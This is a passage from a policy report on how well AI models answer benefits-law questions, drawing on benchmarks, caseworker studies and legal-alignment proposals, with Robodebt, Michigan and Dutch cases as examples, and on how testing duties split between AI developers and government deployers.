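In one published example, the simulated claimant asks how long unspent benefits stay on the card after a Missouri case closes. Federal rules require states to remove the money after 274 days, but a state can count from the last time the person used the card or from the date of each deposit. The tested model explained both options but could not find out which one Missouri used, because the state's policy memos were behind a password. It advised the claimant to assume the stricter rule and ask the state. The answer met three of the example's five criteria. The advice was sensible, and the model could not have worked out Missouri's choice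 by reasoning better, though the state could make its choice known by publishing one sentence.

Other missing facts are in the claimant's own paperwork. Propel asked AI models when someone who had just found a job must report the new income. The best answer was that it depends, and a human adviser would have asked to see the letter stating the person's income reporting threshold. In a second version of the question, the person lived in California and had a threshold of "N/A", which meant they could wait until their next regular report. Only one model, OpenAI's o1, got that right.

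Follow-up questions do seem to help. Averaged across the models in version 1.1, Vals AI reports these scores:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One question, one answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone added 24.5 points and web search alone added 4.5. But on the first version, Vals AI found that conversation raised the average only from 42.9% to 50.0%, so the gain depends heavily on how the test is run and marked. The simulated claimant may also be too helpful, since in the Missouri example its notes included the rule Missouri actually applies, which a real person asking that question would not know.

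Vals AI argues that the bottleneck is data, not model capability, and wants states to publish more and to build chatbots on their internal manuals. Better state websites can't easily explain the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so capability must still matter. Internal manuals can also misstate the law. A chatbot built on DEWR's business rules in 2023 would have told officials that cancellation followed automatically when a job seeker had no excuse, which was the office's practice but not the law. A deployer that supplies its manuals also needs to supply the Act and have someone check the manuals against it.

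The benchmark has the fewest test questions on fraud (six) and denials (three), the areas where the most damage occurred in Michigan and Australia. Models averaged about 41% on each, the lowest scores of any topic, but nine questions are too few to support a conclusion.

### Applying exceptions and writing code

A model can know a rule and still misapply it, especially when the rule has exceptions to its exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this with 225 scenarios drawn from British immigration rules, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy.

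Under the spacecraft law, applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets this requirement if

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but passes through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that person in all three attempts. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and when the researchers ran the other seven ten more times each, it failed every time.

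A month later, under the same model name, it got 67 of 68. GPT-5.4 had already scored 68, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it in April, so the strongest models had largely solved the original test by spring. GPT-5.4 got all 20 harder insurance scenarios right in one setting, and the other three configurations missed one or two.

The April improvement is still a problem for deployers because nobody announced a new version. An agency that tested Opus 4.6 in March would have been using a different system in April. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, fell from 62 to 60 over the same month. That drop may be noise, but an agency could find out only by testing again. Rewording the instructions can also backfire. A prompt written to make the model consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

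None of the 225 scenarios concerns benefits, and Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes a rival product. That product uses a language model to turn legal text into formal rules, which a conventional program then applies. Its answers all matched the answer key, but the key consisted of the product's own coded rules, so the match shows that it applies rules consistently. The paper states that this does not guarantee the rules are right. A program that applied Robodebt's averaging formula would also have matched a key based on that formula, even though the formula was wrong.

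Georgetown University researchers studied the earlier step of turning policy into code. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments with SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in seven states. The team asked chatbots general eligibility questions, and gave GPT-4o the official policy documents and had it summarise the rules. It also had the model fill in a template of rules for each state and write software that decides eligibility. Results were better when the policy was simple and the prompt detailed. Complex policies still needed outside knowledge and human review.

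The team finished these experiments in February 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. Human review is still needed because, if the same model writes the code and the test cases, it can misread a section the same way in both, and the code will pass. A person therefore has to work out the expected answers from the statute.

### What caseworkers do with a wrong answer

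Agencies often say that staff will check what a model produces. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that works. The study recruited 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP, drawn from a bank of 770 based on common errors. Two experts had confirmed the answers. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong.

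The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right, and those with one that was at least 96% accurate got 76% right. The chatbots helped on average, but they also misled some people who would have been right without them. The table covers the 35 questions on which at least some participants received a wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

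| Difficulty | No suggestion | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

If a caseworker's accuracy is a after a right suggestion, b after a wrong one and c with none, a chatbot that is right a share q of the time leaves average accuracy unchanged when

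q = (c − b) / (a − b)

Almost any chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions, because they mostly got those wrong without one. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time to help. That figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it suggests that an agency should test its chatbot separately on the routine questions its staff already handle well.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. How accurate they thought their chatbot was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it actually was. They also ignored good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when their chatbot was always right.

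Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so the control group probably did worse than it would at work. The conditions also favoured the chatbots because experts had vetted the suggestions and nobody had to write a prompt. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers scored 85% on 89 multiple-choice questions but 76% when the same questions were open-ended.

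These results undercut the idea that a benefits agency can make a weak model safe by putting a person at the end of the process. The caseworkers often went along with the computer even though, unlike Robodebt's compliance officers, they were free to disagree with it.

### Discretion, notices and what happens afterwards

All of these tests have an answer key. When a statute uses the word "may", there might be no single right answer to put in the key, only a requirement that someone consider the person's circumstances.

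The closest evidence comes from child welfare. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They compared caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's plan using Llama 3.1, which they could run locally because the files were so sensitive. The language tools could help track progress on those goals, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff most wanted help. Llama 3.1 is far behind current models, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Even a much better model would have only what caseworkers had written down to work from.

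A decision can be correct even if the notice explaining it is useless for an appeal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, studied 50 appeal decisions on California food benefits, using a language model to turn the regulations and the agency's stated reasons into logic. A program then checked whether the reasons fitted the outcome. In one case, the notice correctly said that a single person's income was too high, since it was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082. The researchers then reversed each outcome, so that a notice might give excess income as the reason for approving a claim. The check classified 97.7% of cases correctly, though it was much less reliable at identifying the right regulation, especially for income.

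Real notices go wrong in subtler ways than a reversed outcome. A Robodebt letter could say that someone's fortnightly income was $1,000 and that this was too much for the benefit they had received. The reason fits the outcome, so someone would have to ask where the $1,000 came from to find the mistake.

None of this work tracks what happens to a claimant after a model answers. An AI company can't measure from outside the benefits office how often staff act on a wrong answer, how much people lose as a result, or how rarely anyone corrects it. Vals AI acknowledges that it does not yet weight questions by what is at stake, so a wrong answer about an office's opening hours can lower a model's score as much as a wrong answer about eligibility.

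### Having models follow the law

A developer that can't know the office might at least build a model that respects the law wherever it is used. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this. A model could follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same task, and it could interpret ambiguous instructions using lawyers' methods. Developers could also borrow legal structures such as agency law, under which someone acting for another person sometimes has to ask before acting.

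The paper separates legal ability from legal compliance, and most existing tests measure only ability. A model might explain the Australian fortnightly income rule correctly in a quiz and still write code that averages income when an official asks for it.

If Robodebt's designers had asked a legally aligned model for a program that divides a year's pay into equal fortnights, the request itself would have been lawful. But the model would have had to ask which payment the program was for, because Australian payments use different income periods. If the answer was "Austudy", the model could have pointed to the Act and asked what evidence there was of steady pay. Legal alignment looks most useful here, because Robodebt's designers had misunderstood the law.

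The right response is harder to determine if the official insists. In 2017 the department could have shown the model a legal opinion that approved averaging as a last resort. A model trained to defer to the deployer would then have written the code. One trained to refuse whenever it read the Act differently would be overruling government lawyers, and it would sometimes be wrong, since even the law firms disagreed about income apportionment. A better response would be to state the conflict, stop before the disputed step, and ask for a named official to record the legal basis. That helps only if somebody with authority reads the record. An official could also avoid the question by asking for the arithmetic alone, without mentioning benefits.

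It can also be difficult to tell which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its developer or user is, and where the affected people live. They suggest using location data, among other things, to decide. For benefits, the relevant law is the one governing the payment, and location data can point to the wrong one. For example, a man in Texas asking about his mother's claim in California needs California's rules.

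The law also changes, so a model that relied on training data from before April 2022 would have "must" in section 42AF(2) where the Act now has "may". Looking up the current text would fix that, but the model could then wrongly apply the new wording to old debts such as Amato's, which depend on the law in force when the agency made the payments.

Finally, the law itself may be harsh. A model that followed the Dutch courts before October 2019 would have supported reclaiming the full €10,000. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a lower bound and say a well-aligned system would clearly refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide. They leave less extreme cases open, partly because letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. The Dutch recovery rule is one of those less extreme cases. A model could have followed it and still shown officials,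 in each case, how much larger the debt was than the error.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

Most of the specification and testing practices need something from both sides.

| Practice | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Link rules to the statute | Make the model cite the section and version it relied on | Supply internal rules, and have a lawyer compare them with the Act |
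| Test assumptions | Publish known weak spots, such as local procedure | Try the system on old files |
| Leave each "may" to a person | Train the model to notice discretion and ask who decides | Name the official and give them time to decide |
| Exclude vulnerable people | Make the model follow exclusions reliably | Define them and keep the records current |
| Consult staff and advocates | Study how offices in general use the model | Ask its own staff and claimants |
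| Test before launch and after changes | Test across many jurisdictions, and announce model updates | Write local test cases, and rerun them when the law or model changes |
| Sample decisions and stop if too many are wrong | Keep older versions available for comparison | Draw the sample, set the limit and pause the system |
| Open the system to outside checks | Give auditors access to the model's governing instructions | Publish its own instructions and business rules |

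Most of the work that would have prevented the failures in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands falls to the deployer. An AI company could do everything it is responsible for and still supply a model to an agency that treats a claimant's failure to reply as fraud.

According to Kolt and colleagues, the main US and EU regulations do not require anyone to test whether an AI system complies with the law before launch, to keep testing it afterwards, or to disclose what legal data went into it. In Australia, no general rule makes an agency open its business rules to experts, and no body has the job of auditing automated decisions. The agency must still decide each claim lawfully, whatever software it uses, but a claimant can usually enforce that duty only by appealing after a wrong decision.

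Agencies that do test have little to compare their results with. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* says that each agency runs its own evaluation with "no way to compare notes", and that no AI benchmark exists for the public sector. Public Benefits Bench has since provided one, at least for one programme in one country. But if a Missouri official discovers that a chatbot misstates when unspent benefits expire, an office in another state using the same model still has no regular way to hear about it.
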